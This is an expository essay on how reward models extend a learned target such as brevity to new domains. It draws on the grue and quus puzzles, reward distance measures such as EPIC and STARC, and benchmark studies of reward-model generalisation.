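De Blanc's method stops one step earlier for brevity, because it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He leaves the case of replaced sensors to future work. Going from text to photographs replaces the inputs entirely, so the two domains share no sensor readings that could be used to match them up. He also leaves open a version even closer to the brevity puzzle, in which only some states of a single model have values and the agent has to generalise to the others.

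A developer could still build a map by hand, for example by captioning each photograph and treating the caption's brevity as the photograph's. A captioner that describes everything it detects would write a few words for the canvas and several paragraphs for the crowd, making the canvas briefer. A captioner told to write exactly ten words would make the two images equally brief by word count. De Blanc has a reason to prefer one map to another because his map has to preserve predictions, but the developer has no comparable basis for deciding how long a caption should be.

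### Whether training data can choose the extension

Perhaps more or better text would settle the matter. A small invented model shows how far this can go. Measure bytes, things and time in units of a typical 100-word passage, say 600 bytes, 15 things and 25 seconds. Let the reward be

r = −(w_b × bytes + w_c × things + w_t × time),

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. An ordinary text that is L times as long as the typical passage has the value L on all three features, so its reward is −(w_b + w_c + w_t) × L = −L. Every choice of weights gives every ordinary text the same score. The fit to human comparisons is therefore identical too, however many comparisons the developer collects.

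In the same units, the canvas has 80,000 for bytes, 0 for things and 0.04 for time, and the crowd has 200, 4 and 2. The crowd scores higher when all the weight is on bytes (−200 against −80,000), and the canvas scores higher when all the weight is on time (−0.04 against −2).

Unusual text can narrow the range of possible values for w_b. A line of 10,000 dashes takes up far more storage than a 300-word paragraph, but it mentions nothing and can be read in a couple of seconds. If labellers judge the dashes to be shorter, w_b must be below about 0.18. A developer who anticipates new domains should look for such examples, but this one still leaves the ranking of the images open. Even with w_b at 0.01, the canvas scores about −800 and the crowd no lower than −6. The canvas outscores the crowd only if w_b falls below roughly 0.00005. The threshold is this low because images use so many more bytes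 than text for each second of attention.

The calculation also assumes that the weights for text apply to images, and no text can test this assumption. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reaches a comparable result in a more general setting. It finds that two models that agree on all the attributes in the data must also agree on attributes outside it only under assumptions about how the unseen attributes are related to the observed ones. Where the observed attributes vary in only some directions, the data determine only the part of the hidden concept that lies in those directions, up to a change of scale and origin. In the brevity model, ordinary text varies in a single direction, so the data determine only the sum of the weights.

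### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green and also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

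Goodman argued that mentioning a date in its definition doesn't disqualify "grue", because whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the starting vocabulary. "Bleen" applies to things examined before the date if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

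One can easily construct a grue-like brevity reward that scores text by minus its word count and everything else by plus its byte count. It fits text perfectly but favours the largest image available. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a similar case to Armstrong. Filan wants a high bank balance, and this preference could be extended to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. His past behaviour fits both extensions, and no conservative combination of them is possible because nothing counts as good under both.

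Armstrong concedes that directly opposed rewards do not combine. He replies that a planned reversal should show in what Filan says or does, and that without such evidence we should ignore the possibility, as people ignore grue in empirical matters. That seems right for the bank balance. It is less convincing for brevity, because the byte rule and the time rule each extend something that was already true of short text, so neither requires a strange reversal.

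Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A rival function, "quus", as defined in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A sceptic asks how they know they have always meant plus by "+", and not quus, which would make the answer 5. They never gave themselves an instruction about 68 and 57. They had a rule in mind, but had illustrated it to themselves with what Kripke calls "only a finite number of examples", and quus fits all of them. Verheggen writes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions, so it would apply to "short" too.

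Goodman's riddle is about why past emeralds are evidence for one prediction about emeralds' colour over another. Emeralds have a colour whatever anyone thinks, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks whether there is any fact about what the person meant. A developer could face either problem. One who always cared about viewers' time has a target for images, but the labels failed to convey it. One who never thought beyond text may have no target for images at all, and if asked would be making a new decision while seeming to remember an old one.

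A natural response to the sceptic is that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three difficulties with this. People's dispositions are finite, and don't cover numbers too long to read in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make systematic errors, and regularly forgetting to carry the one does not make someone mean a different function by "+". Finally, what a person means by a word determines how they ought to use it, while a disposition concerns only how they will use it.

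### What the replies do for brevity

Some philosophers answer both puzzles by saying that certain properties are more natural than others. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, and plus is a more natural function than quus, so a word or a generalisation attaches to the natural candidate by default. This answer rules out the reward that favours short texts and enormous images, but it doesn't settle whether an image's brevity should be measured in bytes, things or time, because all three are natural enough.

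Choosing the simplest rule would settle the question, but possibly in favour of the wrong rule. A program that counts bytes takes one line, while one that estimates how long a person needs to take in a picture would require a research project. By that standard the byte rule is simplest, and the crowd is briefer than the blank canvas. A psychologist who starts from viewing times could find the time rule simpler, much as a native speaker of "grue" finds "green" complicated. Armstrong's warning about rewards in general is that if an AI learns from videos of happy people, a reward for producing such videos fits the training data perfectly. He believes, but says he has not proved, that a reward for actual happy people is the next simplest candidate. If he is right, ranking by simplicity would put the wanted extension near the top, but not first.

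Shared practice is closer to what a developer needs. Goodman favoured "green" over "grue" because people have long used "green" to make predictions, and he called such predicates entrenched. Kripke has Wittgenstein answer the sceptic by appealing to a community, whose members accept that a person means plus if that person's answers generally agree with theirs. Wright (1984) allows that one can recover a "thinner" notion of correct usage, but holds that a whole community is no more able than a lone speaker to establish objective meaning. Collecting past examples from a million people won't determine what "short" means if one person's examples don't determine what that person meant by it.

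The thin notion may be enough for measuring a reward model. A researcher needs an order that people recognise and can apply to new cases, but need not show that it was already implicit in the word. Brevity is a problem because people apply it unevenly. English speakers readily talk of short films, speeches and programs, but they call a picture busy, plain or small, and hardly ever short.

The inductive bias of a neural network, its tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit equally well, always produces an extension. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that has to separate wolves on snow from foxes on grass and may learn the simpler difference between white and green. They also cite agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

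Such a choice can be accidental, as the brevity model with three weights illustrates. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights during training. Among weights that add up to 1, this penalty favours setting each to one third. The canvas then scores about −26,667 and the crowd about −69. The model therefore ranks the crowd as briefer with great confidence, although nobody has decided how brevity applies to photographs. Measuring time in different units would change which weights the penalty favours.

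Large pretrained networks might do better, because they have learned from many images and texts that people made for each other, and may have absorbed whatever shared practice exists. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a fragmentation score to test whether a network carries a concept across domains. The method divides the data into regimes and searches each for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to a change in the concept, such as a change in number. It then checks whether the direction from one regime works better in another regime than on random pairs of images. The score is the share of ordered pairs of regimes for which this check fails.

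With three regimes there are 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs, and the direction passes on a pair only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 3² ≈ 0.0056. If it fails on four of the six, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. A small sample makes failures more likely, so a high score can come from too little data as well as from a fragmented concept. A low score across text, speech and images would show that the network has one consistent concept of brevity, though that concept could still be the byte rule.

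### Asking people to rank the images

These arguments suggest a practical test, though it is not an established procedure. A developer could show people pairs of images and ask them, without letting them confer, which image in each pair is briefer. If their answers agree well above chance, they share an ordering that can serve as the target T in the accuracy formula. Otherwise, the reward model has no shared target to generalise to. The developer can still stipulate a target, for example by stating a criterion in words, but the accuracy figure will then be relative to that choice.

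Suppose 20 people judge each pair of images, and for one pair 16 choose the canvas and 4 the crowd. Of the 190 possible pairs of judges, 126 (120 + 6) agree, or 66 percent. If everyone chose by coin flip, agreement would average 50 percent, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 85 pairs of images, so the researcher needs many pairs of images before drawing a conclusion. For comparison, OpenAI's labellers agreed on 72.6 percent of text comparisons, where few people would deny that there is a shared standard to judge by.

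Low agreement can mean that people are guessing or that they are consistently applying different rules. If ten people apply the byte rule and ten apply the time rule, then on pairs where the rules conflict, only 90 of the 190 possible pairings of people agree. That is 47 percent, about what guessing would produce. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher can show the same people the same pairs a week later. People who follow a rule will mostly repeat their answers, in which case the researcher has found two extensions, each with its supporters. People who were guessing will contradict themselves about half the time, which suggests that the target is undefined.

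High agreement can also mislead, because people who find the question senseless but have to answer may all fall back on something obvious, such as picking the smaller picture. Offering "neither" as an answer reduces this. Researchers can also ask a separate group which image is simpler or smaller. If that group's rankings match the brevity ranking, the researchers have probably measured simplicity or size rather than brevity.

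Even a clean result establishes only a convention. The test measures what people are disposed to say, so it is open to Kripke's objection about systematic error. A hundred people can share a disposition that doesn't show what one developer meant. Suppose nearly everyone calls the canvas briefer, and the reward model ranks every pair as they do. The reward model then generalises perfectly by the public's standard. But if the developer wanted short outputs to save storage, it still scores the canvas higher, even though the canvas takes up 400 times as much space as the other image.

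## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Suppose a developer has chosen the byte rule as the target for images. The rule is itself a reward function, so the developer can measure how far a reward model is from it. Pairwise accuracy is one way to do this when the policy produces a single output. Researchers who work on robots and games also need to compare rewards that add up over many steps, and they have developed several distances for this.

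### Why the raw difference misleads

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that Euclidean distance can overstate or understate how much two rewards disagree. This obvious measure squares the difference between the rewards on every input, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no preference, but it puts the new reward very far from the old one. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two rewards that are almost identical numerically, although each favours what the other penalises.

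Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. The policy gains a state's potential when it enters that state and loses it when it leaves. Over a long run, these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the policy cannot change, so the best policy stays the same.

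In this example, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and earns 1 point for every step that ends in the kitchen. γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The last column is the original reward with its sign reversed.

| Move | Original | Shaped | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | 0 |
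| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under both the original and the shaped reward, the robot does best by going to the kitchen and staying there. Under the opposite reward it should stay in the hall. But the raw distance from the original is √(0 + 81 + 100 + 1) ≈ 13.5 for the shaped reward and only √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 for the opposite one.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that adding anything other than potential shaping changes the best policies for some reward in some environment. When the task is to answer one prompt, every answer starts from the same state and ends the episode, so shaping adds the same amount to all of them. This amount is the per-prompt offset that pairwise training data cannot reveal.

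### How EPIC works

A useful distance should be zero between the original and the shaped reward. A metric in the strict sense can't do this, because it is zero only between identical things. A pseudometric can be zero between different things but meets the other conditions for a metric: everything is at distance 0 from itself, the distance is the same in both directions, and going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly.

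Gleave and colleagues proposed a pseudometric called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step removes shaping by replacing the reward R for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently at random. The average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the potential of s. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ also cancels the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

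For the shaped reward in the two rooms, the average is 5 for moves that start in the hall, −5 for moves that start in the kitchen, and 0 overall. The move from hall to kitchen therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The four moves in the table become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the same calculation on the original reward gives the same four numbers.

The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and turns it into the Pearson distance,

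D = √(1 − ρ) / √2.

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so scale no longer affects the distance. The shaped reward is now at distance 0 from the original, and the opposite reward is at distance 1.

To calculate the correlation, the researcher has to choose a coverage distribution, which says how much each transition (a state, an action and the next state) counts. This choice also enters the main theorem, which concerns regret: how much total reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, the regret under R_A of using π_B is at most

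16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of R_A's numbers. K is large enough that neither policy makes any transition, at any time step, more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does.

The bound applies even in environments where nobody has tested the reward, and it shrinks to zero as D does, but it is very loose. In a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 for a uniform coverage distribution. With γ at 0.9, the multiplier in front of ‖R_A‖ × D is then 6.4 million, so the bound is too large to be useful even when D is 0.01.

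The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Gleave and colleagues compared two hand-written rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same best policy, so retraining a policy on each would have suggested that they were equivalent. But the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. The difference matters if the agent can slip, because under one of the rewards it is then worth taking a penalty of 1 to walk further from the cliff, where the penalty for falling is 4.

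In a second test, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Two rewards, one learned from reward labels and one from preferences, had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The same gap appeared after the researchers moved the wall. Four learned rewards are too few to show what a distance of 0.3 would mean for a policy, but EPIC separated the usable rewards from the unusable ones without training any policy.

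### The result depends on the inputs

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, which gains nothing by going there. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from random moves and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

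The same thing can happen without any sequence of steps. Suppose a policy can give eight answers to one prompt. A brevity reward scores each answer as minus its number of lines. A usefulness reward scores it as the number of lines that help the reader minus the number that don't. Four answers have one helpful line followed by padding, and the other four have only helpful lines.

| Lines | Brevity | Usefulness, padded answers | Usefulness, unpadded answers |
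|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | 4 |

On the padded answers, usefulness and brevity both fall by one point with each extra line, so their correlation is 1 and the distance between them is √(1 − 1) / √2 = 0. On the unpadded answers, usefulness rises with length while brevity falls, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is √2 / √2 = 1. On all eight answers together, the correlation is 0 and the distance is about 0.71.

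Neither rule changed between these calculations. A developer who reports that a brevity reward is at distance 0 from usefulness therefore needs to say that the distance was measured on padded answers. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions. That is good advice for a maze, but it requires knowing which inputs are plausible. In a domain where the policy has never worked, choosing the inputs is a large part of the problem.

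The Pearson distance also differs from pairwise accuracy because it depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, not just their order. Suppose one reward scores four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both rewards rank the answers the same way, so pairwise accuracy is 100 percent, but the correlation is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. This difference affects which risks are worth taking. Under the first reward, an even chance of the best or the worst answer has an expected score of 2.5, less than the 3 for the second-best answer. Under the second, it has an expected score of 4.5, more than the 4 for the second-best answer. A policy that can't reliably write the best answer may have to choose between these two options.

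### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC draws its random states independently, so its averages include moves that could never happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward isn't trained on such moves and may score them arbitrarily. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this problem using a reward that was equivalent to the true one on every possible move but returned random noise on impossible ones. In a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, EPIC measured a distance of 0.64 between the two rewards, even though a policy trained on the noisy reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

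Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), changes the conversion step to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′, both drawn from a model of the environment. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are close together. DARD gave the reward with the random noise a distance of 0.

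DARD also did better than EPIC at comparing learned reward networks. In a test with a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed a network trained on preferences slightly nearer the true reward than a network trained on reward labels, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182. But the policy trained on the preference network scored only 32.8 points, while the other scored 82.3. DARD ranked the networks correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference network and 0.050 for the other. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

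Ignoring impossible moves makes sense only if they stay impossible. Wulfe and colleagues intend DARD for settings where the environment will behave much the same after training, and they grant that in other settings, two rewards that differ only on these moves could justifiably count as different. Both EPIC and DARD have a drawback for a developer who wants to know how a reward model generalises. Arbitrary scores on inputs that will never occur may dominate EPIC's result, while DARD mostly avoids inputs unlike the training data, which are the ones the developer wants to know about.

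A grid of 10 by 10 squares has 10,000 pairs of a starting square and a next square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 moves. Possible transitions can also be missing from a sample because nobody recorded them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC's averages stop cancelling the shaping when transitions are missing. They converted the same transition 1,000 times with random potentials, which should always give the same value. The standard deviation of the results was 0 with every transition in the sample, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77 percent missing.

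Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the conversion, taken over states that follow the observed ones, so that most of the leftover shaping cancels. They prove an upper bound on the remaining error that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, assuming that hardly any of the transitions that follow naturally from the observed states are missing.

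They then used the distances to identify which agent had produced a piece of behaviour, by comparing the reward inferred from it with rewards from known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of environment and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. In one drone combat test, accuracy was 64 percent with EPIC and 78 percent with SRRD. Telling agents apart is a weaker test than predicting regret, since two rewards can be easy to distinguish and equally bad.

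### What STARC guarantees

Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC's theorem because its regret bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same total reward. They argue that regret should be compared with the gap between those two policies, because that gap is the largest possible regret.

This leads them to two requirements. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R₁, and likewise J₂(π) for R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

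J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, switching to a policy that R₂ prefers could lose at most 10 percent of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. Soundness therefore sets an upper bound on the worst-case regret. A distance is complete if it also sets a lower bound, meaning that for some constant L above zero, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large value of a complete distance therefore means that some switch would substantially reduce performance under R₁.

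Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete, and that DARD is not complete in some environments. In their counterexample for DARD, two rewards are zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones, yet DARD gives a distance above zero. They then define a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), and prove that every member is both sound and complete. One version converts each reward with

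C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onwards under some fixed policy, such as one that moves at random. S′ is drawn from the environment's actual transition probabilities. For the robot with two rooms, this conversion again turns both the original and the shaped reward into −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. It also removes any difference between rewards that give an action the same average but spread it differently over the possible next states. The method then divides each converted reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

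A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any two distances that are sound and complete also agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues expect little room for improvement. These proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and each distance is defined for a single environment. EPIC does not depend on the environment, but Gleave and colleagues note that no such distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero.

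In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct answer is 0. They estimated 1.71 for the opposite reward, and the rewards in between were in the expected order, so the estimates could rank the candidates but were unreliable as absolute distances. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that computing V can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

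### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

A developer usually learns a reward in one environment and hopes to use it in others. A reward is partially identifiable when several rewards fit the available data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses how much different kinds of behaviour reveal about a person's reward. If people choose better actions more often according to a known formula, unlimited observation determines their reward well enough to rank every policy correctly, so the learned reward's STARC distance from the true reward is 0. People who always act optimally reveal less. For example, if someone always picks the shortest of four answers, their choices don't show whether they prefer the second shortest to the longest.

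Even the favourable result holds only in the environment where the observations took place. In the earlier example, one reward gives 1,001 for X and −999 for Y, and the other swaps these values. If an alternative action always earns 0, both rewards favour the uncertain action at even odds, and the distance between them is 0. When the odds change to 51 to 49, the rewards for the uncertain action average 21 and −19, so they rank the two actions in opposite orders and the distance is 1, the maximum.

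Changing the discount factor can do the same. If the kitchen's potential in the two-room example is raised from 10 to 100, the shaped reward gives 91 for entering the kitchen, −9 for each step spent there and −100 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, going to the kitchen and staying is worth 91 − 0.9 × 90 = 10, so the robot goes. At 0.95 the same plan is worth 91 − 0.95 × 180 = −80, so the robot does better by staying in the hall for 0 points, even though the kitchen is still better under the original reward. The paper proves that any change of either kind can be this damaging where actions matter at all, because some of the rewards that fit the old data are then at the maximum distance from each other.

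A brevity reward learned from text is partially identifiable in a similar sense, because ordinary text fits the byte rule and the time rule equally well. But the theorems do not cover this case. They apply when the environment's behaviour changes and its states and actions stay the same, and moving from text to images replaces the things that the reward scores.

### From text to images

All of these distances need a second reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. When it is unavailable, they suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct if different methods produced it. Such agreement is weak evidence that a brevity reward is correct on images. Reward models trained on the same kind of text may all rank the crowd as briefer than the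 blank canvas because their developers used the same penalty on large weights.

If a developer does have candidate rules, the distances between them limit how close a single reward model can be to all of them. In the earlier example of the canvas, the crowd and the small blank square, suppose we count uncompressed bytes and allow one second to view the square. The byte rule and the time rule then have a correlation of −0.5 on these three images, so the distance between them is √(1.5 / 2) ≈ 0.87. By the triangle inequality, any reward model must be at least 0.43 from one of the two rules. Training therefore can't bring a model close to both, and the calculation doesn't show which rule to prefer.

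Comparing brevity on text with brevity on images is even harder, because a correlation needs two scores for each item and each reward scores only one medium. The developer first has to decide which text corresponds to which image. Suppose four texts score −1, −2, −3 and −4, and so do four images. Pairing them in the same order gives a distance of 0, and pairing them in reverse order gives a distance of 1. The other 22 pairings give values in between. EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all start from a shared set of states and actions, so they don't provide a way to choose the pairing.

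## What benchmarks of reward-model generalisation hold fixed

A benchmark of pairwise accuracy compares each output only with others in the same domain, so it doesn't have to match texts with images. But it needs a label for every pair in every domain, showing which output is better. Whoever supplies the labels decides how the target extends to the new domain, so an accuracy figure depends on that decision as well as on the reward model.

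### Instruction-following as a fixed target

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, wanted to know whether a reward model trained on tasks that people can check, such as writing a grocery list, would stay accurate on tasks that they can't, such as making large advances in AI safety research. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers assembled 69 distribution shifts between domains that people can check. For each shift, they trained a reward model on pairs from one dataset and tested it on pairs from another.

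The intended target is always instruction-following, so the better response is the one that follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues chose this target because it is simple and a developer could use it to specify other goals, for example by instructing a system to help users unless their requests are harmful.

ChatGPT supplied much of the target. It generated 24 of the datasets, with GPT-4 filtering the results, and contributed to another 33, mostly by writing the worse response in each pair. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8 percent of the labels on average. The exception was a set of comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views, for which the undergraduate agreed with only 14 of 23 labels. Those labels record which comment received more upvotes, so the target is popularity, and a reward model could do badly on it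 and still be good at judging whether a response follows an instruction.

Some reward models generalised surprisingly well. One, built on Meta's LLaMA-30B language model and trained on Python programming problems, correctly ordered 84 percent of pairs about US history. LLaMA-30B is far weaker than current models, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but the methods Clymer and colleagues used to interpret it still apply.

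### Elicitation

A reward model can do badly in a new domain because it lacks the ability to judge the outputs or because it learned a different target. Clymer and colleagues try to separate these explanations with a measure called elicitation, the share of pairs a model orders correctly out of those it is capable of ordering correctly. They calculate it as

elicitation = S ÷ T.

S is the model's accuracy in the new domain after training only on the old one. T, its capability, is its accuracy after training on up to 650 examples from the new domain with the best of seven training methods. When the domain changed from Python to US history, S was 84 percent and elicitation (S divided by T) was 87 percent, so T was about 97 percent.

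Suppose a reward model trained on English orders 60 percent of Spanish pairs correctly. If training on Spanish pairs raises this to only 62 percent, elicitation is 60 ÷ 62, or 97 percent, and the model probably does poorly because it knows little Spanish. If training raises it to 95 percent, elicitation is 63 percent. The model could have judged the Spanish responses, but its English training led it to reward something else.

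The measure is less informative when capability is low. In the first Spanish case, a model that guessed would score 50 ÷ 62, or 81 percent, so a model can score high without learning the intended target.

T can also be too high. Training on the new domain may teach the model a skill it lacked. Clymer and colleagues suspect this happened with a set of logic puzzles, on which the much smaller LLaMA-7B reached 99 percent after training. The new data may also contain a cue that gives the answer away, and for some datasets they calculated T on a version without the cue. In both cases, the inflated T makes a model that lacks an ability look as if it has learned a different target.

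### Tests that separate two targets

Python and US history are very different subjects, but a good answer in either usually follows the instruction and is accurate, fluent and helpful. A reward model that favours any one of these qualities could do well on both. To find out which one a model had learned, Clymer and colleagues built "probing shifts", in which qualities that go together in the training data conflict in the test.

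In a simplified example from one of these tests, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though using them would earn $100. A lower-case answer follows the instruction, but someone who wanted the money might answer in capitals. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the answer in capitals higher. In another test, the instruction is to answer a question incorrectly, and the models still scored accurate answers higher.

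Elicitation averaged 85 percent on the extreme shifts, such as from Python to history. It averaged 53 percent on the probing shifts, which is close to what guessing would give because capability was near 100 percent on most datasets. The model could be guessing throughout, or it could be right on some tests and wrong on others. Accuracy far below chance on a single test is more informative, because if two targets disagree about every pair in the test, a model with 10 percent accuracy under one has 90 percent under the other.

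One of the probing shifts is nearly the same as the brevity problem. In every training pair the better response is shorter, and in every test pair it is longer. A model that learned only to favour short responses would score 0 percent on the test if the target is instruction-following and 100 percent if it is brevity. The reward model still favoured shorter responses when the researchers drew a tenth of its training examples from the set where the better response is longer. In a separate test of sycophancy, 6 examples out of 650 were enough to change its behaviour. Clymer and colleagues count the continued preference for shorter responses as a failure, although a developer who wanted short responses would want the model to behave this way.

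The researchers also compared the reward model with a rule that ignores instruction-following and picks the response with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the language model before it becomes a reward model, so low-perplexity responses tend to resemble the internet text the model learned from. The reward model agreed with the instruction-following labels on 66 percent of test pairs and with the perplexity rule on 70 percent. It therefore generalised slightly better as a measure of perplexity than of instruction-following, which it was supposed to have learned.

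This doesn't prove that the model had learned the perplexity rule. If it had, models should have followed the rule more closely in the test when it worked better on their training data, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Training on data where the rule was usually wrong should also have reversed the pattern, and it didn't. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have picked up features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence for this weak. It is easier to show with a probing shift that a model did not learn the intended target than to identify what it learned instead.

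They collected 15 of the hardest shifts into the GENIES benchmark, where they measure success by

differential elicitation = (S − Z) ÷ T.

Z is the accuracy of the perplexity rule, so a reward model that had learned only this rule would score zero. Standard fine-tuning scored 4 percent, against a rough ceiling of 48 percent. The best method looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that distinguishes better responses from worse ones. It scored 12 percent and was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. One of the 15 shifts involves training a model on mathematics and testing it on the Reddit comments, so part of the benchmark measures how well the model predicts upvotes.

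### Reward models that ignore the image

GENIES keeps one target by design, but other studies combine datasets that different people made for different purposes and assume the target is the same. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that receive an image, a question about it and two answers. They trained each model on one of three datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested it on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4 percent when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs and 68.1 percent when they came from another.

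The three datasets differ in how their makers collected answers and labels, but Li and colleagues assume that they share the objective of faithful and helpful responses, and that some representation of the input predicts the labels consistently in all of them. Under these assumptions, the 23-point drop is a failure to generalise.

There is good evidence that the models were taking a shortcut. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy within each dataset by only 1.2 points on average, so the models could predict the labels almost as well from the wording of the answers alone. In POVID, the worse answer is a standard answer with invented details added, so a model can learn that irrelevant description is bad without checking the image. The model trained on POVID ordered every POVID test pair correctly, but its accuracy fell to 47.8 percent on one of the other datasets.

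To measure how much the models relied on such patterns, Li and colleagues trained a second reward model on text alone and split the pairs in each unfamiliar dataset by whether it got them right. The ordinary model, which could see the images, was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right than on those it got wrong. They then trained new models with more weight on examples where the text-only model failed, which raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent.

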